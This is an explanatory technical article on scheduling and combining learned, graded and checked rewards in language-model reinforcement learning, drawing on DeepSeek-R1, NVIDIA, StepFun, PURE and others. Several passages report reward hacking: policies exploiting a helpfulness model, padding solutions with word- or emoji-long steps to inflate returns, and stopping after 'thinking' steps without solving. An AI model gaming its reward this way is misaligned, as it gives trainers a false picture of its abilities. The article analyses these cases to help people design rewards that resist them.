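DeepSeek trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of answers to non-reasoning questions. The labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, so they were not direct human preferences. DeepSeek-V3 compared each pair four times, with the answers in random order because judges can favour whichever comes first. DeepSeek averaged the four judgements and kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1. It also kept preferred and rejected answers similar in length across the dataset, so that the model would not simply learn to favour long ones.

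The preference model scores only the final summary that the user sees. Guo and colleagues wanted to judge the summary's usefulness while interfering as little as possible with the reasoning. The separation is only partial, because when a summary scores high, GRPO also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, whether or not that reasoning was sound.

The safety model was trained on answers to 106,000 prompts, with each answer labelled safe or unsafe. It scores each answer on its own, and it scores the whole output because the reasoning can contain harmful content even when the summary is harmless. Each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and its answers received only the matching score.

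The benchmark gains after stage 4 may overstate the improvement for users. DeepSeek-V3 labelled the helpfulness pairs using the Arena-Hard prompt format, so the policy trained on a score modelled on one of the benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo judged the benchmark answers, which reduces the overlap, but the two models could still share preferences that people don't have.

### A rising reward and a falling code score

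Guo and colleagues report that training for more steps with the preference reward may lead to reward hacking. A plot in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* covers about 700 steps, during which the helpfulness reward trends upwards while the pass rate on Codeforces programming problems falls. The pass-rate axis runs from 0.28 to 0.36, so the fall was at most about eight percentage points.

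The plot is weaker evidence of exploitation than the experiments with stronger reference judges. It tracks programming skill, which is not the ground truth for helpfulness, and includes no independent measure of helpfulness. Guo and colleagues interpret the result as the policy learning to exploit biases in the helpfulness model, but the policy could also have become more helpful and lost some programming skill because both abilities depend on the same parameters. Human ratings of answers from early and late in the run would help distinguish these explanations. Either one is a reason to train against the helpfulness model only briefly.

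### Why DeepSeek kept reward models away from reasoning

Guo and colleagues used no neural reward models for reasoning tasks in either reinforcement learning stage, whether to score final outcomes or individual steps, because they had observed policies exploiting such models during large-scale training. They say that retraining the reward model in response takes substantial computing resources and complicates training.

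Retraining the helpfulness model would plausibly take a lot of compute, since it has the same 671-billion-parameter architecture as R1, plus a layer that outputs the score. But one pass through 66,000 pairs in batches of 256 takes only about 260 updates, so a single retraining might have been feasible. Retraining repeatedly over thousands of steps, with fresh answers and labels each time, would have taken much more compute.

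DeepSeek could use answer keys and tests instead of preference models for reasoning, but not for writing or general helpfulness. Without preference models, reinforcement learning would have had no direct signal for those goals. Fine-tuning on good examples partly made up for the lack of checks. Guo and colleagues say they handled such tasks with supervised training on human-annotated data, followed by only hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

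### How much the case says about timing

Guo and colleagues report no comparison of different start points for the preference reward. They tested removing only the language bonus, and did so in a smaller model. The 400-step figure is therefore a practitioner's choice. The Codeforces plot supports some limit, but not that particular number.

DeepSeek used the preference model late and only briefly, and the two choices may have different effects. Brief use limits how much the policy can exploit the preference model. Late use means that no subsequent stage can overwrite what the policy has learned about preferences or repair any damage from exploiting the model. The policy is also at its most capable by then, which is a risk if, as Huang and colleagues suspected, stronger policies find flaws that weaker ones miss.

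An informative experiment would keep the number of preference steps at 400 and move them to the beginning, middle or end of the run. A second set of runs could keep the late start and vary the number of preference steps. Without such comparisons, the main evidence on timing comes from the schedules other laboratories have chosen.

### Schedules at other laboratories

Three technical reports give enough detail for a rough comparison. *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes an image-and-text model from the Chinese company StepFun. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describe two generations of reasoning models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The last column of the table is the number of steps multiplied by the number of answers per step. The DeepSeek figure is the estimate above.

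| Source | Place of the preference stage | Steps | Answers scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | At the end, alongside checked prompts | 400 | about 100,000 |
| *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* | Between two stages of checked rewards | 300 | 1,230,000 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade* | Before all checked rewards | about 800 | 820,000 |
| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | After instruction following and tool use, before code | about 30 | 61,000 |

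The number of scored answers varies by a factor of twenty across the runs, and runs with more steps don't always score more answers. StepFun's 300 steps involved about twelve times as many scored answers as DeepSeek's 400, so a limit stated only in steps is hard to transfer to another run.

StepFun trained for 600 steps on checkable tasks, then 300 on preferences, then 500 on checkable tasks that required the model to combine several of its own attempts. StepFun says it chose this order to establish solid reasoning before turning to subjective preferences. The preference stage used only prompts without a definite answer, and a reward model compared each output with a reference from a stronger model. StepFun also penalized known problems, for example by giving a reward of zero to any output with a fabricated citation. The rewards for checkable tasks also relied partly on a language model,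 GPT-OSS-120B, which decided whether answers to general visual tasks were correct.

#### NVIDIA's change of order

NVIDIA's first generation is the clearest counterexample to DeepSeek's order, because the preference stage came first. The team had earlier tried training on mathematics and code before preferences. It switched because preference training made answers less wordy and repetitive, which gave the later mathematics stage a stronger start and reduced the number of steps it needed. (Other researchers also move from learned or graded rewards to hard ones, for reasons that have more to do with the learning signal.)

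One of these models has 8 billion parameters and can answer with or without long reasoning. Its score on LiveCodeBench v6, a programming benchmark, rose from 56.7 to 67.2 during the preference stage, even though that stage included no programming prompts. So a fall like the one in DeepSeek's plot is not inevitable, even after 800 steps. The quality of the reward model seems to matter. NVIDIA used one with 72 billion parameters, and in a separate test on a 7-billion-parameter policy, smaller reward models led to worse results in mathematics and code.

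The preference stage did lower the same model's score on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit, from 70.8 to 50.1. The next stage rewarded obeying such instructions and raised the score to 90.4. If preference training had come last, no later stage would have repaired the loss. The policy also kept most of what it had learned about preferences through the later stages. Its Arena-Hard score rose from 70.0 to 90.1 in the preference stage and was still 87.9 at the end of training.

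Like DeepSeek, NVIDIA did not use its reward model on mathematics or competitive programming prompts, though it applied the model at a different point in training. In early experiments that left mathematics prompts in the preference stage, performance on AIME 2025 dropped by 2 per cent.

In the second generation, NVIDIA moved instruction-following training to the front, ran it for about 180 steps, and cut the preference stage to about 30. It also added a KL penalty to the preference stage to protect other abilities, although its general setup has none. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* attributes the new order to better fine-tuning data and harder training tasks, and says the best order depends on the model's behaviour. This time, preference training barely affected instruction-following scores, while instruction-following training could harm preference scores, so it made sense to put the preference stage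 later.

The 30 steps understate the influence of learned preferences, however. Just before them, the policy went through *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes answers and a teacher model supplies a signal for every token:

advantage of a token = log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability)

If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.4 and the student gives it 0.2, the advantage is log 2, or about 0.69, and the update makes the token more likely. One of the three teachers had already trained on the preference reward. A distillation run raised the score on the hard prompts of a newer version of Arena-Hard from 71.5 to 85.5 in 52 steps, so the policy probably had much of the preference model's influence before it trained on the preference reward directly.

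### Gradual mixing, and doing without a mixed stage

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, describes a run that starts with rule-based rewards alone and gradually adds general tasks scored by a reward model, but it gives no step counts or weights. The team found that its reward model favoured long answers, and that offline tests and corrections often failed to prevent this during training. It therefore monitored whether answers were growing longer without any gain in task success, and recalibrated the reward model when they were. Recalibration keeps the learned reward in use for longer than a fixed cut-off would, but it requires the retraining that DeepSeek wanted to avoid.

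Some developers can do without a learned reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, explains that answers to every prompt in its reinforcement learning data could be checked automatically for correctness, so the team never needed a reward model whose noise might dominate the updates. This approach requires goals that programs can check, and DeepSeek could not check general helpfulness that way.

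DeepSeek has since dropped the mixed stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialist models, each with reward signals for its own domain, and then combining their abilities through on-policy distillation. The final model learns to match these teachers instead of optimizing a preference score alongside hard checks. The training signal shrinks to zero as the model succeeds, so training doesn't push a reward model's score beyond what a teacher achieved. The model can still inherit a teacher's flaws, so DeepSeek still has to decide when to stop training any specialist that uses a learned reward.

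## Moving from graded to pass-or-fail rewards during a run

DeepSeek began with hard checks and added a learned preference score at the end. When every question has an answer key, a developer can also do the reverse, starting with a *graded* reward, which gives partial credit, and gradually shifting weight to a strict pass-or-fail check. The graded reward helps a weak policy get started, and the strict check determines the reward by the end. *The Good, The Bad, and The Hybrid* (Sahoo, 2025) compares both orders on the same model and data, which the laboratories' technical reports do not do.

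### A small test of both orders

Sahoo trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems with numerical answers. Each run lasted 200 steps, with four sampled answers per question. The hard reward gave 1 for an exactly correct answer and a small bonus, such as 0.2, for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required tags, with the total capped at 1. The continuous reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

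- **Correctness:** how close the number is to the right one.
- **Perplexity:** how predictable the text is to a language model, with more predictable text earning more.
- **Reasoning quality:** length, words that mark steps, and mathematical symbols.
- **Consistency:** whether the number reached in the reasoning matches the final answer.

Of these four scores, the first uses the answer key, the second uses a language model's probabilities, and the other two are hand-written rules. None is a trained reward model, but the experiment is still relevant to reward models because a policy can raise any score of this kind without getting more answers right.

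The correctness part of the reward gives near misses almost full credit. It adds three terms: one that shrinks with the relative error, one that shrinks with the difference in order of magnitude, and a bonus for being within a factor of ten. If the right answer is 72 and the model writes 70, the terms are 0.97, 0.99 and 1 before weighting, compared with 1 each for the right answer. The wrong solution can make up that difference by being slightly more predictable or longer, even though 70 may come from a completely mistaken method.

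The scheduled runs combined the two rewards as w(t) × hard + (1 − w(t)) × continuous. In the continuous-to-hard run, the weight at step t was

w(t) = 0 before step 50, (t − 50) / 100 from step 50 to step 150, and 1 afterwards

At step 75, for example, the hard reward had a weight of 0.25. The hard-to-continuous run reversed the weights. The hard reward averaged about half the weight in both runs, so they differed only in the order.

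| Reward | Correct, of 100 test problems | Final perplexity | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 40 | 2.18 | 0.862 |
| Continuous | 28 | 2.28 | 0.911 |
| Continuous to hard | 33 | 2.25 | 0.755 |
| Hard to continuous | 33 | 2.19 | 0.904 |

According to the paper's abstract, the hybrid schedules converge faster and are more stable, but the results don't support this. Stability here is 1 / (1 + the variance of the reward), so a reward that gave every answer the same score would get the maximum of 1, even though the model could learn nothing from it. Even by this measure, neither hybrid beat the continuous reward. Convergence is the step at which accuracy first reached its maximum. That was step 4 or 5 in all four runs, long before the schedules began to change at step 50.

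Sahoo suggests that the continuous reward led the policy to improve its perplexity instead of its accuracy. But the policy trained on that reward ended with the highest (worst) perplexity, which doesn't fit that explanation well. The hand-written rules may have mattered more, since Sahoo notes that a policy can earn credit for reasoning by inserting words like "first" and "second" without any real logic.

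The evidence is also thin, because Sahoo ran each configuration once and tested it on 100 problems. If the test results are treated as independent samples, the largest difference, the 12-point gap between the hard and continuous rewards, has a standard error of almost 7 points and could be due to chance. The two hybrids tied, but the real difference between them could be more than 10 points in either direction. If each step used one question, as the stated batch size of 1 suggests, a whole run scored only 800 answers, fewer than DeepSeek's first reinforcement learning stage scored in two steps.

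### Why a graded reward might help at the start

*Curriculum learning* means training on easier tasks before harder ones. Sahoo describes the schedule as a curriculum applied to the reward, in which the standard for earning credit rises while the questions stay the same.

The case for starting with graded rewards is strongest when correct answers are rare. If the policy solves a question with probability p, a group of G samples contains no correct answer with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. At a 5 per cent success rate, about 81 per cent of groups of four contain no correct answer, so a pass-or-fail reward provides no learning signal from them. At 40 per cent, the figure is 13 per cent. Real datasets mix easy and hard questions, which makes groups with no correct answer more common than this at the same average success rate. Still, Sahoo's policies solved between 28 and 40 per cent of the test problems,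 so the pass-or-fail reward probably gave a usable signal on many training questions. A dataset of questions that the policy almost always fails would be a better test.

### What potential-based shaping guarantees

Adding extra rewards to speed up learning is called *reward shaping*, and it can change what the policy learns to do. In a well-known example, a simulated cyclist received a bonus for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in circles, collecting the bonus on each lap. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that avoids this:

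F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the current state and s′ the next one. The *potential* Φ can be any function that assigns a number to each state, such as an estimate of how close the state is to success. The discount factor γ sets the weight of later rewards. Adding F to the original reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. For example, a cyclist who rides in a circle returns to the same potential and, if γ is 1, gains no total reward from F.

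Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other change to the reward except multiplying it by a positive number can make the optimal policy worse in some environment. But other bonuses don't always do harm. For instance, if a pass-or-fail reward is averaged with a learned score between 0 and 1, and the score has less than half the weight, a wrong answer can't earn more than a right one.

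For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. With γ = 1, the bonuses along an output add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the prompt. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in every final state, because any remainder would alter the total reward. Suppose the potential is an estimated chance of success, and two solutions to the same problem develop as follows:

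| | Potential over time | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promising solution | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, then 0 at the end | +0.3, +0.2, −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Failing solution | 0.4, 0.6, 0.3, then 0 at the end | +0.2, −0.3, −0.3 | −0.4 |

The bonuses differ along the way, which can help an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps, but their total is the same for every output to a given prompt. A reward model's score for a finished output varies between outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't meet this condition. GRPO with one reward per output can only use a score that varies, because subtracting the group's mean removes any bonus that all the outputs share. The theorem's guarantee therefore doesn't cover a learned score that affects such a run, unless the score is just a rescaled version of the true reward.

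*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning by allowing non-zero potentials at the end of an episode.

Another way to restore the original objective is to phase out the bonus on a schedule. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) introduced PIES, a method for bonuses of any form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), PIES shrinks the bonus during training so that the optimal policy is the original one by the end. This is a good argument for lowering a learned score's weight to zero. But the guarantee concerns which policy is optimal, and a finite run may not reach that policy. If a policy learns to exploit the graded score early, it has only the remaining steps to unlearn this. According to *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement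 Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), it is also an open question how fast the reward can change without destabilizing the learner.

### How quickly to lower the graded score

He, Gutiérrez Basulto and Pan (2025), in *From Sufficiency to Reflection*, compared several rates of decline. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to search documents and answer questions that require several facts. The reward was

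R = answer score + a(t) × (0.6 × thinking + 0.3 × sufficiency + 0.3 × reflection)

The answer score measured word overlap with the correct answer and kept its full weight throughout. He and colleagues prompted another language model, without training it as a reward model, to score the quality of the reasoning and whether the retrieved documents were enough to support the correct answer. The reflection term used the answer key to reward the policy for correcting a wrong answer and penalize it for changing a right answer to a wrong one.

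The weight on these extra terms stayed high for most of the run and then fell sharply:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + exp((t − 0.9T) / 10))

where T is the total number of steps. In a run of 200 steps, the weight would be 0.95 at step 150, 0.5 at step 180 and 0.12 at the end. It never reaches zero, so the argument behind PIES doesn't strictly apply.

This schedule came first or second on each of four question-answering benchmarks. Linear decay did worst, with exact-match accuracy an average of 2.35 points lower. It did worse even than keeping the weights fixed, which suggests, as He and colleagues also argue, that the extra scores were still useful when the linear schedule was already reducing them. The benchmarks contain only 1,625 test questions, so chance could account for part of the gap. The result is also specific to a judge that sees the correct answer when it rates the documents. A judge that doesn't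 see it might be easier to exploit, and an earlier decline could then work better.

### Groups where lowering the weight changes nothing

A schedule can look gradual on paper and still act like an on-off switch on the questions where the policy always fails. When every output in a group fails the check, the factor 1 − w cancels out of the advantages, as noted earlier. If sᵢ is the learned score of output i, its advantage is

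Aᵢ = (1 − w)(sᵢ − mean(s)) / ((1 − w) × std(s)) = (sᵢ − mean(s)) / std(s)

Take four wrong answers with learned scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.255:

| Weight on the hard check | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 | +1.57, 0, −0.39, −1.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.04, 0.02 | +1.57, 0, −0.39, −1.18 |
| 0.99 | 0.009, 0.005, 0.004, 0.002 | +1.57, 0, −0.39, −1.18 |
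| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | no learning signal |

*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) points out that GRPO doesn't need reward-model scores to have a common scale across prompts, because it standardizes them within each group. But this standardization also cancels the effect of any schedule that works by changing the scale of the scores.

In Sahoo's continuous-to-hard run, the continuous reward's weight fell from 1 at step 50 to 0.01 at step 149. A group of wrong answers that all used the required tags would have received the same advantages at both steps, but would have provided no signal at step 150.

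The effect matters most on hard datasets, where a graded reward is most useful. With a 5 per cent success rate and groups of eight, about two-thirds of groups contain no correct answer, and lowering the graded reward's weight does little to limit exploitation in those groups.

There are two exceptions:

- **No division by the standard deviation.** *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) examines a variant of GRPO that omits this step. The top answer's advantage in the example would then be 0.4 at w = 0, 0.04 at w = 0.9 and 0.004 at w = 0.99, as the schedule intends.
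- **The small constant ε in the denominator.** It matters only when the rewards are nearly equal. With a constant of 0.0001, the advantages keep 96 per cent of their size at w = 0.99 and 72 per cent at w = 0.999.

Groups in which every answer is correct have the same problem. In *Think Outside the Policy* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025), the policy writes one of the eight answers in each group with a worked example in its prompt. In one version, that answer earned a bonus for being correct, which declined as 1 − t/T. If all eight answers are correct, the one with the bonus gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38, whether the bonus is 1 or 0.01. For two Qwen3 models, the bonus lowered the average on six mathematics benchmarks by about one point but raised the average on three other benchmarks by 1.0 and 2.6 points.

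He and colleagues noticed that groups with very different rewards can receive almost identical advantages, and they removed questions that the policy always or never answered correctly. Without this filter, exact-match accuracy on the HotpotQA benchmark fell from 41.0 to 18.8 per cent. They say that groups of all-correct or all-incorrect answers give zero advantages and noisy updates. But with their mixed reward, the advantages are zero only if the extra scores are also equal. If the extra scores differ, they affect the update at full strength, which may have contributed to the collapse. This can't be the whole explanation, because a run trained without the extra scores also collapsed for a time.

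Applying the weight after standardization, as described earlier for gradients, restores the gradual decline. Gates, such as those in HERO and VeriGate, are another remedy.

### Letting measurements set the weight

In the schedules so far, someone chooses the steps at which the weight changes before knowing how fast the policy will learn. *Teach to Learn* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) instead ties the weight to the share of questions that the policy can't yet solve. Its method, HATCH, doesn't use a reward model. When all eight attempts at a question fail, the policy reads a reference solution, writes four hints and tries again with each hint. An ordinary verifier scores the new attempts, so the scores are reliable, but they measure success with hints. The policy has to work without hints after training, and too much practice with them can hold back its unaided performance.

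At each step, HATCH computes smoothed shares of the questions with no correct unaided attempts and of those with some correct and some wrong. The weight on the hinted attempts is

β = κ × pᵞ, limited to the range 0 to 1, where p = unsolved / (unsolved + partly solved)

κ controls the strength of the weight β, and γ controls its steepness (this γ is not a discount factor). The best value of γ in the experiments was 5. With that value and κ = 1, the weight would be 0.59 when p is 0.9, 0.24 when p is 0.75 and 0.03 when p is 0.5. HATCH multiplies the advantages by β after standardizing them, so standardization doesn't cancel the weight.

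The table gives average accuracy on nine mathematics benchmarks for a model with 8 billion parameters.

| Weight on hinted attempts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No hints (ordinary GRPO) | 47.58 |
| Fixed | 44.96 |
| Linear decay | 48.25 |
| Exponential decay in stages | 51.25 |
| Set by the share of unsolved questions | 53.76 |

A fixed weight did worse than using no hints, and the measured weight beat the better clock-driven schedule by 2.5 points. The comparison may favour the measured version somewhat, because the researchers tried three values of γ and used the best. It is still more direct evidence for measurement than the retrieval study, which compared only schedules fixed in advance.

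#### Testing rewards with short forks

The share of unsolved questions can show when a policy needs help, but not which reward would help it most. Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *RHYVE*, test that directly in robot control, using small sets of candidate rewards that people or language models have written as code. The procedure is:

1. Save a checkpoint of the policy and everything else needed to continue training.
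2. Make one copy for each candidate reward and train each copy briefly on its own reward. These short runs are called *forks*.
3. Score all the copies on the same measure of success at the task.
4. Repeat the forks to see whether the same reward keeps winning.
5. Do this at several checkpoints during training.

A comparison counts as informative if the same reward wins at least 75 per cent of the repeated forks and the lower confidence bound on its lead is above 0.01. If one reward wins consistently from the first informative checkpoint onwards, RHYVE uses it for the whole run. If a second reward reliably overtakes the first, it uses a two-stage schedule. If the results are unclear, it doesn't switch.

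On FrankaCabinet, a simulated robot-arm task, no comparison at checkpoint 500 was informative at any fork length. At checkpoint 1,000, forks of 200 or 400 updates gave a reliable winner, but shorter ones didn't. The policy was apparently too weak at first for the choice of reward to make a consistent difference. Fork length could also change which reward won. At checkpoint 1,500, one reward won with forks of 50 or 100 updates and a different one won with forks of 400, and all three results counted as informative.

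Wu and colleagues then compared training on the stricter reward from the start with schedules that began with a graded reward and switched to the stricter one later. Each figure is an average over eight runs.

| Schedule | Peak success score | Final success score |
|---|---|---|
| Strict reward throughout | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Same, with extra training equal to the cost of the forks | 0.339 | 0.019 |
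| Graded reward, switching at 50 | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Graded reward, switching at 100 | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Switching at 50 raised the average peak by 0.174 over the strict reward alone, but the results varied so much between runs that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.305). The switch helped in five of the eight paired runs and hurt in three. Extra training closed most of the gap in peak performance, but not in final performance. If the switch times and checkpoints use the same units, the best switch came long before the forks became informative, so the forks don't explain why 50 was better than 100. In another task, every method reached the maximum score, so a graded start was unnecessary.

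Nobody has shown that RHYVE works for language models, and it would probably need longer forks there. In the rubric experiments, quality under a weak judge improved for 200 steps or more before it declined. A 50-step fork from an early checkpoint would make that judge look better than it is, because the fork would end before the decline began. The extra training also grows with the number of checkpoints, rewards and steps per fork. Comparing two rewards at three checkpoints with 50-step forks takes 300 extra steps, before any repeats.

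#### Choosing between a clock and a measurement

Using measurements to adjust the reward during a run doesn't always help. Wu and colleagues also tried three simple rules that repeatedly reselected the reward, and the rules' average peaks were between 0.051 and 0.113, compared with 0.215 for using the strict reward throughout. HATCH probably avoids this problem because it adjusts one weight smoothly, using counts from 128 questions at every step, while the reselection rules could switch rewards on weak evidence.

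Unlike a weight based on unsolved questions, a clock limits how long the policy trains on a learned score. If many questions are too hard for the policy, the unsolved share and the weight both stay high, giving the policy more time to find the score's errors. HATCH is less exposed to this risk because a verifier checks its hinted attempts, but a reward model in the same role would be vulnerable. A developer could let the unsolved share lower the weight early and use a clock to set the step by which it must reach zero. Because neither signal measures how wrong the learned score has become, the developer would also need to compare the score with ground truth during the run. ABC-Align, for example, sets the weight from an estimate of the score's bias.

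## PURE: a step-level reward model with a small share of checked answers

The continuous-to-hard schedule ends with every answer checked, so every question needs an answer key. If only some questions have one, a developer can check those answers throughout training and score the rest with a learned reward model. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach using a process reward model and answer keys for one question in ten. Its method, PURE (Process Supervised Reinforcement Learning), also changes how the step scores are combined, because the usual method of summing them made training collapse almost immediately.

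### From step scores to a training signal

Cheng and colleagues trained their process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset of mathematics solutions in which people labelled the correctness of individual steps. The model gives positive scores to steps that look right and negative scores to steps that look wrong.

The training algorithm also has to take account of what each step leads to. It usually does this with the *return*, which adds a step's own score to the scores of all later steps:

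Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the score of step t, and γ is a discount factor, which PURE sets to 1. Training makes a step more likely if its return is above a baseline.

This sum has no fixed upper limit. If an unnecessary step scores above zero, adding it raises the return of every step before it. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a policy exploited this even though every final answer was also checked. The policy wrote more and more short steps, some only a word or an emoji. One such solution had a return of 146, while a right answer alone was worth 1.

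When some scores are negative, the policy can also gain by stopping early. Cheng and colleagues give an example from training, a nine-step solution to a question about rotating a complex number. The first three steps, which the paper calls "thinking", only set out the approach and scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The other six carried it out but contained mistakes, and their scores totaled −0.17. The thinking steps therefore had returns of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and the update made them much more likely. Stopping after the third step would have raised the total score from 2.54 to 2.71.

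The policy learned to think without solving. When asked to evaluate a sum of trigonometric terms, it described seven steps of analysis, ending with combining the results, but never substituted any numbers.

### Scoring a solution by its worst step

When people use a process reward model to pick the best of several finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its lowest step score. PURE uses the same rule in training. If w is the worst step, the *min-form* return is

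Gₜ = r_w for steps up to and including w, and 0 for later steps

The steps before the worst one share the blame because they led to it, while later steps get none because they can't change the minimum. In a blog post about the project, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) say they decided against multiplying the scores because a product doesn't work with negative scores and shrinks towards zero in long solutions.

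To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE transforms the scores and then adds them as before:

rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

A lower temperature T puts more weight on the lowest score. Cheng and colleagues used T = 0.1. The table shows the returns for a made-up solution with a mistake in step 3.

| Step | Score | Return, sum-form | Return, min-form (T = 0.1) | Return, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
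| 1 | 0.9 | 2.2 | −0.40 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.3 | −0.40 | 0.09 |
| 3 (mistake) | −0.4 | 0.5 | −0.40 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.06 |

Under the sum, even the mistake has a positive return, because the later steps' scores outweigh its own. Adding five more steps that each score 0.6 would raise the first step's return from 2.2 to 5.2 under the sum but leave it at −0.40 under the minimum. At T = 1, the transformed scores approximate the minimum poorly.

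Adding steps to a solution can't raise its lowest step score, but removing steps can. A one-step solution has only one chance to get a bad score.

*PRPO* (Ding, Lv and colleagues, 2026) argues that using only the minimum step score discards the information in the higher ones. The loss looks small in the paper's own tests. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the PRPO method, which uses every step score, reached 64.4 per cent on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 64.2 for PURE, a difference of one question out of 500. GRPO on final answers alone reached 61.2.

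Another way to stop padding, besides taking the minimum, is to keep every step's reward at or below zero. Gao and colleagues subtracted a threshold from each score and capped the result at zero, so that no step could add to the total. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) estimates the probability that a solution that is sound so far stays on course after each step, and uses the logarithm of that probability, which is never above zero, as the reward. Its policy trained on sums of these rewards, without checked answers, and showed no sign of exploitation. The problem with the usual sum therefore seems to come more from rewarding unnecessary steps than from addition itself.

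### The three training arms

Cheng and colleagues used about 8,000 problems from the MATH dataset and compared three rewards:

- process scores only, with no answer key;
- checked answers only, with a key for every problem;
- process scores on every problem, plus checked answers on a random tenth of them, about 800.

Each step used 64 problems with eight sampled solutions each. In the mixed arm, a token's advantage was

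(verdict − average verdict of the other seven) + (min-form return − baseline)

and the first bracket was absent for the 7,200 problems without a key. Both brackets had the same coefficient. PURE kept the process score on checked problems too, so it is not a gate like HERO or VeriGate.

The table gives average accuracy on MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Before training | Process only | Checked only | Both |
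|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

The mixed arm did best on all three models, with a tenth of the answer keys that the checked-only arm used. But its 53.3 average depends heavily on AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions. The mixed arm solved 33 of them, and the other two arms solved 24 each. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three arms averaged between 45.3 and 46.0. The gain for Qwen2.5-7B is more convincing, since the mixed arm beat the checked-only arm on four benchmarks and tied on the fifth.

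These scores also come from each run's best saved checkpoint, so a later collapse doesn't lower them. This favours the process-only arm, which collapsed in every experiment. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, its process reward jumped at step 270 while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The checked-only and mixed arms stayed stable for the full 500 steps.

Step scores also sped up learning. Both arms that used them matched the checked-only arm's MATH-500 accuracy in about 30 per cent of the steps. Training time probably fell by less, because the reward model has to score every solution. In Ding and colleagues' setup, scoring raised the time per step from 47 to 81 seconds. With that increase, 70 per cent fewer steps would cut training time by roughly half.

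### What the minimum and the checked answers each contribute

Taking the minimum changes how the training algorithm uses the learned scores, and the checked answers add information that those scores lack. *Logs of PURE*, Cheng and colleagues' training record, includes runs with other numbers of checked answers, which help separate the two effects. All the runs below used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and about 8,000 problems.

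| Problems with checked answers | Sum-form | Min-form |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | collapsed at step 25 | 49.3, exploited at step 270 |
| 80 | not tested | 48.3 |
| 800 | collapsed at step 25 | 53.3 |
| 8,000 | 51.2 | 50.9 |

With 800 checked answers, the sum-form run failed as early as the sum-form run with none, and by step 80 both policies scored around 30, well below the untrained model. With all 8,000 checked answers, the sum-form run was stable and did about as well as the min-form run. Using the minimum therefore appears to matter most when checked answers are scarce.

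Gao and colleagues' policy padded its solutions even when every answer was checked, which seems to conflict with that stable run. The padding probably arose because their reward model gave positive scores to meaningless steps. PURE's reward model gives many bad steps negative scores, so it would penalize that kind of padding.

The results don't establish 10 per cent as the best share. With AMC 2023 again left out, the averages for 80, 800 and 8,000 answers are 44.1, 46.0 and 45.6. Another run with a 10 per cent share, using 8,000 answers among 80,000 problems, averaged only 49.4 on all five benchmarks. With 80 answers among 8,000 problems, though, about half of all training steps contain no checked problem, which is a practical reason to doubt very small shares.

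#### How much a tenth can correct

Suppose a worthless answer beats a correct solution by d on the process score. On a checked problem the correct solution gets an extra 1, so the worthless answer's lead becomes d − 1. If a share q of problems is checked and the policy behaves the same way on all of them, the average lead is

(1 − q) × d + q × (d − 1) = d − q

At q = 0.1, the checks cancel a wrong answer's lead over a correct one only if that lead is smaller than 0.1. If an empty answer scores 0.65 and the worst step of a correct solution scores 0.4, the empty answer still earns 0.15 more reward on average. To reverse that, the checks would have to cover more than a quarter of the problems or carry more weight.

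Checking a tenth of the problems may still be enough if it keeps the policy from drifting towards empty solutions while they are rare. Once they are common, the checks have less effect, because eight empty solutions to a checked problem all get the same verdict, so the verdicts cancel out.

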